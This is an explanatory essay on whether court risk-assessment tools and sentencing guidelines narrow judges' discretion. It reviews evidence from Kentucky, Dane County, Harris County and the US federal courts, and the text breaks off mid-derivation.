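# Whether Judicial Discretion Narrows When Courts Adopt Predictive Tools

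## Judicial discretion and the tools courts use

Judicial discretion is a judge's freedom to choose among several lawful decisions. Two judges may pass different sentences for similar burglaries without either making a legal mistake, and one may release a defendant whom the other would keep in jail. Over the past few decades, courts have begun to give judges statistical tools to help with these choices. These are usually risk assessment tools, which use a formula or model to turn facts about a defendant into a score for the risk of reoffending or missing court. Some courts also provide advice on how to respond to the score. Other software compares a draft sentence with past ones or assigns cases to judges.

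Judges still make the final decision almost everywhere these tools are in use, but they may not decide as freely as before. A tool's prediction may pull a judge's decision towards it, or make an unusual decision harder to defend, even where the law has not changed. Most of the research on whether this happens is American, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in their review of the field, *Man and Machine* (2026), and the strongest of it concerns bail.

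### What a judge decides, and within what limits

Soon after an arrest, a judge sets bail, the terms on which the defendant can leave jail while the case is pending. Nothing has been proved yet, so the decision depends on whether the defendant is likely to return to court and whether they are likely to commit a crime in the meantime. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives the legal aim as the lowest bail that will secure both court appearance and public safety. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of the trial reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), judges choose mainly between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. Kentucky judges in the period Albright studied made the decision in a few minutes by phone, after a court officer had described the defendant and the alleged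 incident.

Sentencing follows a conviction and involves more considerations than bail. The judge decides whether the offender goes to prison, for how long and on what conditions, weighing the risk of future crime alongside proportionate punishment, deterrence and the prospects for rehabilitation. A bail decision can be checked against whether the released defendant returned to court, but no later event shows whether four years was the correct sentence for a robbery. Findings about bail therefore do not automatically apply to sentencing.

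*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects the debate over court algorithms to the much older debate between rules and standards. A rule, such as a set bail amount for each charge, is clear and predictable but ignores any circumstance its drafters left out. A standard, such as "the least restrictive terms that will bring the defendant back", lets the judge respond to those circumstances but makes decisions somewhat less consistent. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, has used both. A rigid schedule once governed bail for misdemeanours there and tied release to the ability to pay, so many poor defendants stayed in jail. In 2019, a consent decree (a court-approved settlement) gave magistrates more discretion, chiefly in the more serious misdemeanour cases.

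Statutes set the outer limits of a judge's choices. They fix minimum and maximum penalties at sentencing, and they can remove entire options at bail. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Illinois Pretrial Fairness Act abolished money bail, sharply restricted who is eligible for detention and raised the state's burden of proof at detention hearings.

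Guidelines work inside those limits. A legislature or commission publishes a recommended sentence range for each combination of offence and criminal record, and the judge may depart from it, usually by giving reasons. Guidelines bind judges more firmly in some places than in others, so they provide an early test of whether structured advice narrows discretion. Appeals are the last constraint, and a loose one, because a higher court generally leaves a discretionary decision alone if it was reasonable, even if the appeal judges would have decided otherwise.

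Judges can have less discretion in practice than the law grants them, because workload, habit and fear of bad press also rule out options. Kentucky shows how large this difference can be. From June 2011, bail judges there received recommendations, which they could override by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone. Their legal discretion was almost unchanged. If they still began to decide differently, the change was entirely in how they used that discretion.

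Judges may also use little of their discretion even without a predictive tool. Manchanda and colleagues studied some 22,000 bail cases decided by 21 Harris County magistrates and tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, in effect a flow chart at most five questions deep. They first set aside the decisions that no good tree could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. For 17 of the 21, the trees then matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. This result is less striking than it sounds because magistrates refused a personal bond (release without payment) in 82.5% of all the cases, so the rule "always refuse" would do nearly as well across the whole set. Still, the relevant comparison is between a judge with a tool and a judge with habits, since every judge's decisions follow some regular patterns.

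### How the Public Safety Assessment produces a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a bail tool that the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 past cases. Its workings are public. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that helps courts use the tool, lists nine factors about the defendant and three outcomes to predict: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Each prediction uses a different selection of the factors.

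| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | Yes | Only if 20 or younger with a current violent offence |
| Current violent offence | | | Yes |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | As "any prior conviction" | Yes | As "any prior conviction" |
| Prior felony conviction | As "any prior conviction" | Yes | As "any prior conviction" |
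| Prior violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court in past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed court more than two years ago | Yes | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | Yes | |

Each factor carries points, with more points for factors more strongly associated with the outcome in past cases. Court staff add up the points for each outcome, and the whole calculation can be done by hand. The totals for failure to appear and new arrest convert to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk, and the total for violence converts to a flag that is either present or absent.

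The tool does not consider the defendant's race, gender, job or family life, and it counts the current charge only as violent or not violent. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges that someone with a clean record who faces a first-degree violent charge therefore scores very low.

*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) checked the PSA against 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. Among defendants with the lowest score for failure to appear, 90% made their court appearances, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. On the scale for new criminal activity, the share who avoided it fell from 92% at the lowest score to about 60% at the highest. The violence flag was less accurate. The scores therefore separate people into groups with different odds, but nearly half of the defendants with the highest score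 for failure to appear still came to court, and judging whether such odds justify keeping someone in jail requires more than the score.

### From prediction to recommendation

A prediction is a tool's estimate of what a person will do. A recommendation applies a policy rule to that estimate to advise the judge on the decision. People often call the two together "the algorithm", which obscures the choice of policy rule, where most of the political decisions are made.

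With the PSA, that step is set out in a separate local document, often a grid with scores for failure to appear on one side and for new arrest on the other. Officials assign a level of release to each box. APPR's guide advises a team from local agencies, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police, to pick the level that local stakeholders typically want for people with those scores, and to decide whether certain serious charges should raise it. This is a policy choice that more data would not settle. Even if statistics show that 30% of a group will miss court, the appropriate level of supervision depends on what the community will spend and tolerate, and on how much it objects to jailing the 70% who would appear.

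Places that use the same tool choose different responses to its scores, so the same defendant with the same scores can get opposite recommendations. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a violence flag moves a defendant up one risk level out of five, and the first four levels all carry a recommendation of release. Someone at the second level moves to the third and gets closer supervision. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), the same flag together with a violent current charge leads to "No Release Recommended", unless the charge is too minor for detention to be lawful. Both formulas, and Dane County's, also conflict with the instructions that come with the tool. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) rules out detention and financial conditions anywhere in the grid, yet New Jersey recommends against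 release, New Orleans sends defendants at its top level to a detention hearing, and Dane County recommends cash bail.

Political decisions have also changed New Jersey's formula. In June 2022 the governor signed a law on gun offences, and within weeks the judiciary revised the formula to reflect it, according to the New Jersey Courts directive *Criminal Justice Reform* (2022). In the current version, certain weapons charges lead to "No Release Recommended" whatever the defendant's scores.

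Courts that adopt a predictive tool must also decide how to word its recommendations. In New Jersey, the recommendation for the highest-risk defendants was once detention or, failing that, release on strict conditions, and one trial judge denied the prosecution's request to detain such a defendant. In March 2017 court administrators changed the text to a plain recommendation against release. According to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017), they explained that they had never meant the two options to carry equal weight.

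The clearest case is Kentucky's cut-off, the score at which the recommendation changes. Before adopting the PSA, Kentucky used its own checklist, which ran from 0 to 24 points and counted 14 and above as high risk. The 2011 law recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14. That was 90% of defendants, while judges were then granting such release in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have been 4, and calls the choice of 14 a "normative decision". The legislature wanted more people released, but it could have used the same predictions to recommend release for fewer.

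### Four ways to put a tool in front of a judge

Albright arranges the possibilities in order of how much the decision relies on the tool:

1. **No tool.** The judge decides from the file and the hearing.
2. **Prediction only.** The judge also sees a risk score or category and makes of it what they will.
3. **Prediction with recommendation.** The judge sees the risk level and advice on the decision, and may override the advice.
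4. **Binding rule.** The formula settles the outcome.

In June 2011, Kentucky added a recommendation to the risk prediction judges already received, without changing how risk was calculated. Researchers keep returning to this case because most places introduce the score and the recommendation together, so nobody can tell which one changed judges' behaviour. Studies in which an algorithm outperforms judges usually compare having no tool with having a binding rule, but hardly any court faces that choice because a human nearly always makes the final decision.

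But the line between a prediction and a recommendation is not perfectly clear. Kentucky's judges heard only "low", "moderate" or "high", not the points behind those labels, and somebody had decided where "high" begins. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that choosing a threshold is generally a normative decision, so any tool that reports categories already contains some policy, even before anyone makes a recommendation.

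### Which tools are in use

Most of these tools are far simpler than the term "AI" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that they mostly rest on classical statistics, with a short list of factors and fixed weights. They found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Researchers disagree about what kind of model COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the Loomis case, uses, because its owner publishes little about it. Albright describes it as a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reconstructions suggesting it is close to an ordinary linear formula.

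The PSA is still spreading. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that have adopted it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and nearly 150 counties and cities, with new starts in 2026 in California, North Carolina and South Dakota. The list comes from the tool's supporters and gives only start dates, so some of those places may have stopped using it. The evidence for New Mexico is stronger. Severson and colleagues report that 12 of its 13 judicial districts had the PSA by December 2025, with release grids that vary between districts. The counts for other bail tools are older. *National Tools*, an earlier inventory, found that 11 counties used COMPAS for bail, though much of the public argument has been about that tool.

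The best inventory of risk assessment at sentencing is out of date. The appendix to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) lists 27 states with some form of it and six more where at least one county used or permitted it, but many of the entries rest on documents from 2015 or before. The list shows that the practice became common, but it is little help in identifying which judges see a score today.

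Language models are newer than risk scores and mostly do a different job. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common uses were legal research and document review. Similar-case systems are also newer than risk scores. They retrieve past judgments that resemble the case at hand, and some issue a "deviation alert" when a draft judgment differs from those in cases the system treats as similar.

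Software can also affect a case before any judge opens the file, by assigning it to a judge, a panel or a procedural track. This is called case allocation. A tool that does it leaves each judge's discretion intact but determines who will exercise it in a given case, which can matter a great deal. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases in Harris County, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Court records leave out details that magistrates hear in the room, so some of the matched cases surely differed in ways the records don't show. But those differences should lower both figures, so they would not by themselves explain the gap of about 20 points.

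## What narrowing means and how it is measured

A tool can narrow a judge's discretion in at least five ways. It can reduce what the law allows the judge to do, make different judges' decisions more alike, move decisions closer to its own output, limit the reasons the judge considers, or make an unusual decision harder or riskier for the judge. Any of these can happen without the others, and one can increase while another decreases. People tend to treat them as the same, partly because the best-known sentencing reform aimed at several of them at once.

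### Five kinds of narrowing

Legal authority shrinks when a statute or binding formula removes an option the judge used to have. The legal text shows the size of the change, so measuring it doesn't require statistics. For example, when the US federal sentencing guidelines were binding, a range that began at 60 months could end no higher than 75, even if the statute alone allowed up to 20 years. Most predictive tools don't remove any options, so if they narrow discretion, they must do it in one of the other ways.

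Between-judge variation is how much outcomes for similar cases depend on which judge hears them. Researchers measure it in courts that assign cases at random. Each judge gets roughly the same mix of cases, so lasting differences in their jailing rates or average sentences must come from the judges. The measure describes the bench as a whole. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) point out in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that the variation would stay the same if a harsh judge and a lenient one swapped habits.

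Chance inflates this measure, sometimes badly. Even identical judges will have somewhat different average sentences, because some happen to draw more serious cases. In federal data for 1986–87, the raw gap between two judges was typically about 31% of the average sentence. When Anderson and colleagues reassigned each courthouse's sentences at random, as if its judges did not differ, the same calculation still gave about 24%. Any study that reports a raw spread without correcting for chance will therefore overstate how much judges differ.

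Decisions track the tool when seeing its output makes a judge more likely to do what it recommends. The agreement rate cannot show this, since a judge may agree with a recommendation they never saw. The measure is influence:

Influence = P(match | shown) − P(match | not shown)

Here P is the probability that the judge's decision matches the recommendation. If judges match it in 75% of cases when they see it and in 70% when they don't, the agreement rate is 75% but the influence is only 5 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise define a tool's effect as the difference between decisions made with it and without it. The cleanest way to measure that difference is to randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees the output.

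Where nobody has run such an experiment, researchers can sometimes use a tool's cut-off score instead. Suppose a tool recommends jail at 10 points and release at 9. Defendants with 9 and 10 points are nearly the same, so a jump in the jailing rate between them probably comes from the change in the recommendation. Researchers have used the cut-off in Virginia's sentencing tool this way. The method provides little evidence about defendants far from the cut-off, and it fails if the staff who fill in the form adjust scores to move defendants across it.

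Judges may also come to consider fewer reasons. A judge who used to ask about a defendant's job, family and remorse might stop asking once the file includes a score. There is no standard measure of this change. One could build on the Harris County decision trees, which Manchanda and colleagues also used to rank facts by how much the predictions for each magistrate depended on them. Comparing those rankings before and after a court adopted a tool would show whether fewer facts were important afterward, though only among facts that the court records.

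Finally, a judge may keep every legal option but find some of them harder to use. Departing from the usual outcome can mean writing reasons, risking reversal on appeal or taking the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. In Kentucky, judges formally needed only a few words on the phone to override a bail recommendation. The deviation alerts in some Chinese courts may make departure harder. Researchers cannot observe this difficulty directly, so they look for a time when it changed and check whether departures changed too.

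### An example with two judges

An invented example shows how one of these kinds of narrowing can occur without the others. Judges A and B each hear the cases of 100 similar defendants. A jails 30 and B jails 60. The court then introduces a tool that recommends jail for 20 of every 100 defendants, without any change in the law.

| What happens | A jails | B jails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 30 | 60 | 30 |
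| Both move to the middle | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| A follows the tool, B ignores it | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Both follow the tool | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If both judges move to 45, the bench becomes uniform, but neither judge has lost any legal authority. Neither is following the tool, which recommends jail for far fewer people. They may have seen each other's figures and worried about standing out.

If A jails only the 20 defendants the tool flags and B ignores the tool, A is more constrained than before, but the gap between the two judges has grown from 30 to 40. A study of variation between judges would find that discretion had widened, while a study of A alone would find that it had narrowed, even though both used accurate figures.

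The jailing rates also don't show how much the tool changed A's decisions. Suppose A starts following the tool completely, so A's jailing rate falls from 30% to 20%. If A's original 30 included all 20 of the flagged defendants, A already matched the tool in 90 cases out of 100, and the tool's influence is 10 points. If the original 30 included none of them, A matched it in only 50 cases, and the influence is 50 points.

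Even judges on the uniform bench may disagree about individual cases. Auerbach and Sobel (2026) observe in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* that two judges who each grant asylum half the time may agree in every case, in none, or in anything between. In the invented court, A and B could each jail 45 entirely different people and agree only on the 10 whom both release. The difference between two judges' rates is therefore the minimum share of cases on which they disagree. Measuring their actual disagreement requires knowing what a second judge would have decided in the same case, and courts rarely ask a second judge.

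Canadian refugee appeals partly avoid this problem because they are decided in more than one stage. *Judicial Errors*, a study of those appeals, uses the stages to calculate that decision-makers would disagree in at least 17% of cases, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods. This is a high level of disagreement given that the average approval rate is only 14%.

But the usual methods can also exaggerate differences between judges. Earlier research on US asylum cases had found large gaps, such as grant rates from 9% to 81% among Los Angeles judges hearing Chinese applicants. Auerbach and Sobel reanalysed 92,218 applications in 16 immigration courts, comparing each judge only with colleagues who could have received the same case, and found limited disparity and substantial potential agreement. This result is probably due in part to how they defined the outcome. About 60% of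 the applications ended without a grant or a denial, for instance through withdrawal, and they counted all of these as "not granted". Many such cases would have ended the same way under any judge.

Agreement between judges also doesn't make their decisions right. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* treats inconsistency between judges and judicial error as separate criteria. If A and B jail the same 45 people, they are perfectly consistent but may still be jailing too many.

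### The federal guidelines as a binding rule

The US federal courts tried to make sentencing more uniform with a paper grid long before courts worried about algorithms. Until 1987, a federal judge could impose almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum, and appeal courts rarely interfered. In a well-known experiment reported in 1974, 50 judges received identical case files. For one defendant, the proposed sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine. The experiment probably overstated the judges' differences because they answered by post and made different assumptions about parole, but it alarmed people across the political spectrum.

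Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that took effect in November 1987. The judge placed each case in a grid of 258 boxes, with 43 levels of seriousness along one side and six categories of criminal history along the other. The judge then had to choose a sentence within the box's narrow range, unless the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped to investigate someone else, or the judge explained on the record why the case was unusual in a way the Commission had not adequately considered. The reform therefore both reduced judges' legal authority and made it harder for them to depart from the range.

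It also seems to have made judges' sentences more alike. Anderson and colleagues studied 77,201 cases from 26 court offices that assigned cases at random, and corrected for chance variation. The expected gap between two typical judges fell from 17% of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. Measured in months, the gap fell by a smaller proportion, from 4.9 to 3.9, because average sentences had become longer.

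*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) cites a second study, by Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, that had a similar result. That study found that the judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. These percentages are small because crimes, and therefore sentences, differ so much. The choice of judge can still add months to a sentence, whether for fraud or murder.

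It is harder to say how much of the change the guidelines caused. Congress had passed severe mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. They estimate that about half the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not fall under the guidelines, yet variation had already dropped by then. They also measured the sentences judges announced, not the time prisoners served. Before 1987, a parole board used its own grid to decide how long most prisoners served, and it may already have been reducing the differences between judges. The Act abolished parole, so differences in time served may have narrowed less than differences in sentences.

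### What happened when the guidelines became advisory

In January 2005, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. In December 2007, *Gall* required appeal courts to defer to reasonable sentences outside the guideline range, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to depart from the range because they disagreed with the Commission's policy. The sentencing grid remained in use, but judges had regained most of their legal authority. If the binding rules had been keeping judges' sentences similar, those sentences should now have diverged.

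The first evidence came from Boston, where Ryan Scott studied ten judges and found that the judge's effect on sentence length had almost doubled. Some judges still sentenced below the guidelines in about 16% of cases, while others increased their rate to as much as 53%. Yang objects that many of Scott's statistical models were not significant, and that variation grew more in Boston than in the average court.

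Yang then matched sentencing records with judges nationwide and kept the courthouses that passed a test for random assignment of cases to judges, which left 270,334 cases from 2000 to 2009. The table shows the effect of drawing a judge one standard deviation from the courthouse average. The columns in months show how much longer a harsher judge's sentences were. The last column shows how much more often a more lenient judge sentenced below the guidelines when the prosecutor had not requested a lower sentence to reward the defendant's help.

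| Period | Position of the guidelines | All prison sentences | Without mandatory minimums | Judge-initiated departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Apr 2003 | Binding | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 – Jan 2005 | Binding, strict appeal review | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| Jan 2005 – Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
| Dec 2007 – Sept 2009 | Advisory, deferential appeal review | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

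These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which describe the gap between two typical judges. If judges' effects follow a bell curve, as Yang assumes, that gap is about 1.13 standard deviations, or roughly 3 months in the first period and 6 in the last. The earlier study also counted acquittals and probation as sentences of zero, while Yang's figures in months cover only people who went to prison.

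Yang concludes that variation between judges doubled after *Booker*, but the data on sentence length only partly support this. The doubling is measured from 2000–03, and about half of the increase had occurred by 2003–05, when the guidelines were still mandatory and appeal courts were reviewing departures most strictly. Variation grew by a third between 2003–05 and the last period, and the margins of error overlap. In cases without a mandatory minimum, it barely changed, from 3.2 months to 3.3.

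The departures are better evidence. In April 2003 a federal law, the PROTECT Act, made appeal courts examine departures afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge. Judges could still depart, but they ran a greater risk of reversal. They departed less often, and the differences between their departure rates shrank from 4.3 points to 3.2. After *Booker* and *Gall* removed that pressure, the differences grew to 7.4 points, well outside the margin of error. This is roughly what one would expect if judges respond to the consequences of departing as well as to what the law permits.

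The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) followed judges in 30 cities through 2017 and measured the percentage by which each judge's sentences differed from the guidelines. The average gap between the harshest and most lenient judge in a city rose from 18.2 points just after *Booker* to 23.7 after *Gall* and 27.6 after 2011. The gap widened overall in 25 of the 30 cities. Because it depends on the two most extreme judges in each city, the standard deviation is a better guide. The standard deviation rose from 5.8 to 7.7 and then only to 8.3 over the same periods.

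Oklahoma City was an exception. Law360, a legal news service, reported that variation there shrank after *Booker* even as sentences moved further below the guidelines, from a little over 7% below them in 2007–11 to more than 19% in 2011–17. Its judges had gained freedom and used it in much the same way, whereas the two judges in the invented court converged without any change in the law.

Local habits can also weaken the effect of a legal change. *Legal Change and Sentencing Norms in the Wake of Booker*, a study of federal drug trafficking cases, concludes that courts largely fitted reforms from above into their existing practices. Habits may partly explain why the effects of *Booker* took time to appear. Yang found that judges appointed after the decision departed from the guidelines more often than colleagues who had served when the guidelines were binding. For predictive tools, this suggests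 that a trial lasting a year or two could miss a slow effect, because the judges in it learned to decide without the tool and their successors may never have done so.

### Discretion that moved to prosecutors

Limiting a judge's discretion can give other people more. Under the binding guidelines, the charge and the facts of the crime largely fixed the sentence, so the people who controlled those gained power. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an undercover agent who helps set a suspect's prison term by deciding how much of a drug to buy from them. Prosecutors gained the most. Before 1987, a judge or parole board could offset an unusually harsh charge, but the guidelines left them much less room to do so.

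Prosecutors also differed from each other. Only they could request a sentence reduction to reward a defendant's help, and in 1994 defendants received this reduction in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania. The 1999 study did not measure whether these differences grew as those between judges shrank, so its 11% gap leaves out the effect of which prosecutor a defendant happened to face, which may have mattered just as much.

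Prosecutors also complicate the evidence from after *Booker*. When Yang removed cases with mandatory minimums, the measured effect of a harsher judge on sentence length fell by 49% in the first advisory period and 38% in the second. Random assignment should give every judge a similar share of such cases if prosecutors choose the charges before a judge is assigned, but they can add charges once they know who the judge is. The published version of the research, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), concludes that prosecutors appear to do this selectively, depending on the judge. If so, prosecutors cause some of the apparent variation between judges.

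The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Sentencing Disparity* (2015) attributes more of the disparity to judges. It found that prosecutors' use of discretion changed little between 2005 and 2012, while similar offenders continued to receive different sentences from different judges. Both findings can be true, since prosecutors may have been adjusting charges to judges all along. That would help explain why the gap exists but not why it grew.

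Predictive tools can also give the person who chooses the charge more influence over who stays in jail. This happens if judges closely follow recommendations like New Jersey's, because the current charge affects both those recommendations and the Public Safety Assessment's scores. A study that compared only the judges would show only greater consistency.

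## Agreeing with a tool and being influenced by it

People who worry that judges will defer to predictive tools usually have two psychological effects in mind. Anchoring is the pull of a number seen first on a later judgment. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice when other available information points elsewhere. Together they suggest an argument that runs as follows:

1. The judge sees the tool's output and pays attention to it.
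2. The output moves the judge's decision towards what the tool recommends.
3. The output also displaces other information about the defendant.

If all three premises are true, a judge with full legal authority will end up deciding much as the tool would, but any of them could be false. A judge might not read the printout, or might read it and decide as they would have anyway. They might also move towards the tool's assessment because the printout listed a missed court date that nobody else had brought up, in which case they have simply learned something relevant.

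Numbers can anchor judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges decided invented cases, along with court data that support the same conclusion, and other researchers have studied anchoring among prosecutors in Shanghai. In the usual experiment, though, the anchor and the answer are on the same scale, such as a suggested sentence and a final sentence, both in months. A bail judge who reads "5 out of 6" still has to work out what that means for the defendant, so automation bias is probably the bigger worry at bail. Workload affects how people respond to automated advice, and bail judges are often in a hurry.

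### How the Dane County trial worked

Dane County, Wisconsin, is a good place to look for automation bias. Its bail hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes, and an afternoon session covered 20 to 40 people. The county also hosted a randomised trial of how risk scores affect real judges' decisions, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues believe was the first of its kind (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2022).

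*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial's procedure. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, county staff calculated Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores for eligible defendants before their first hearing. Staff printed the results for the hearing if the case number was even, and the software blocked printing if it was odd. A clerk assigned the numbers in order as cases arrived, so prosecutors could not steer a defendant into one group. The printout contained the scores, the age and criminal history used to calculate them, and a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit).

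Court commissioners conduct these hearings in Dane County, and one of them, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. The trial is therefore almost entirely a comparison of his decisions with and without the printout. Differences between judges have little effect on the result, but the trial cannot show whether the tool makes judges' decisions more alike, and another judge might have responded quite differently.

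The first premise clearly held. The tool was about as prominent as it could be without being binding. Hanson ordinarily read the printout at the hearing and often asked the lawyers, who had copies, to refer to it or to explain why they disagreed with it. If a hearing was about to end without any mention of the tool, the staff member who had prepared the printout often spoke up.

### How much of the agreement was influence

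Ben-Michael and colleagues compared Hanson's decisions with the tool's recommendations in 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each person's first case. The table combines their results for the two groups.

| Tool recommended | Judge chose | Not shown (943 cases) | Shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
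| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| **Judge matched the tool** | | **659 (69.9%)** | **716 (75.5%)** |

The judge matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it. Showing it to him raised the agreement rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true influence is probably between 2 and 10 points, and most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

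Much of the agreement between the judge and the tool would have occurred by chance, because the tool usually recommended release and the judge usually ordered it. In the group without printouts, the tool recommended a signature bond in 64% of cases and the judge chose one in 75%. Random choices made at those rates would match 57% of the time.

Judges agreed with the tool in 70% of the cases in which they never saw its output. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report this figure as how often judges who received the output followed it.

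The influence also does not show up in the overall bail rate. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group. When he had the printout, he chose release more often for people with favourable results and cash bail more often for the others, and the two changes cancelled out. This helps explain why Imai and colleagues, who looked at average effects on the judge's decisions, reported little impact.

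Even when he had the printout, the judge overrode the tool in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. He rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond.

### What moved the judge

The 5.6 points measure the influence of the whole printout, not just the recommendation. Hanson told the researchers he looked first at the score for failure to appear and at any missed court dates, especially recent ones. He then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and then looked at the score for new arrests. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he suspected it came from a debate about community standards and had little evidence behind it. Some of the measured influence may therefore come from a judge learning facts about a defendant's record.

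Hanson's account of what influenced him may be unreliable, however. He said he paid little attention to the violence flag, yet 15% fewer of the flagged defendants received signature bonds when he had the printout. County staff suggested that the printout simply set out long criminal histories more clearly. The flag may also have affected him more than he realised. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because the scores, the history and the recommendation all arrived on the same sheet, whereas they arrived separately in the Kentucky reform that Albright studied.

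The trial provides less evidence about the third premise, displacement. The judge still had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and defence lawyers still told him about family, work and ties to the area. If anything, the printout added to his information. But nobody measured how much weight he gave each fact, so he may have listened less closely to the lawyers when he had a score.

A small average effect could also hide a large one in difficult cases. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The judicial officer called it "a close call" and went along with the PSA. If judges use the tool mainly to break ties, it will leave most decisions unchanged but determine many of the close ones, where judges would otherwise have used their discretion most. One hearing cannot show how often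 this happens, and the published averages do not separate close cases from easy ones.

The tool's true influence may also be greater than 5.6 points. Hanson thought that as he got used to the tool, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in the cases without a printout. If he was right, the tool affected both groups, so the difference between them leaves out part of its effect.

The tool may have made this one judge's decisions more uniform, but the evidence is weak. In a larger set of 2,262 hearings from the first year, Greiner and colleagues found that the variance of cash bail amounts was about half as large when he had the printout. At least half of the amounts were zero and the largest was $1 million, so a few very large bail orders could produce a difference of this size. The test the researchers used also works poorly on such skewed data.

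### What the final data added

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise the results for the full 30 months, with two years of follow-up. They again found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when he did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% to 30%. The summary gives no overall agreement rate to compare with the first-year figures.

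These changes had no detectable effect on what happened afterwards. New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly. Danser and colleagues suggest that this was because the PSA's scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and because bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

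The second reason makes the lack of change in arrests almost useless as evidence about influence. If the printout changed about 6% of decisions and only 5% of defendants respond to bail, it would change the behaviour of about three defendants in every thousand, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect.

Officials liked the tool anyway. Hanson called it the best one he had and said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on outcomes. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) wrote in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county planned to print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

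### Whether the judge became more accurate

If the tool were displacing better information, the judge should have made more mistakes when he saw it. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. One is a signature bond followed by a new arrest. The other is unnecessary cash bail, imposed on someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because that person was never given a signature bond.

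Random assignment offers a way around this. Some share of defendants would avoid a new arrest if they all received signature bonds. The judge gives some of these people signature bonds and imposes cash bail on the rest:

Would avoid arrest = correct signature bonds + unnecessary cash bail

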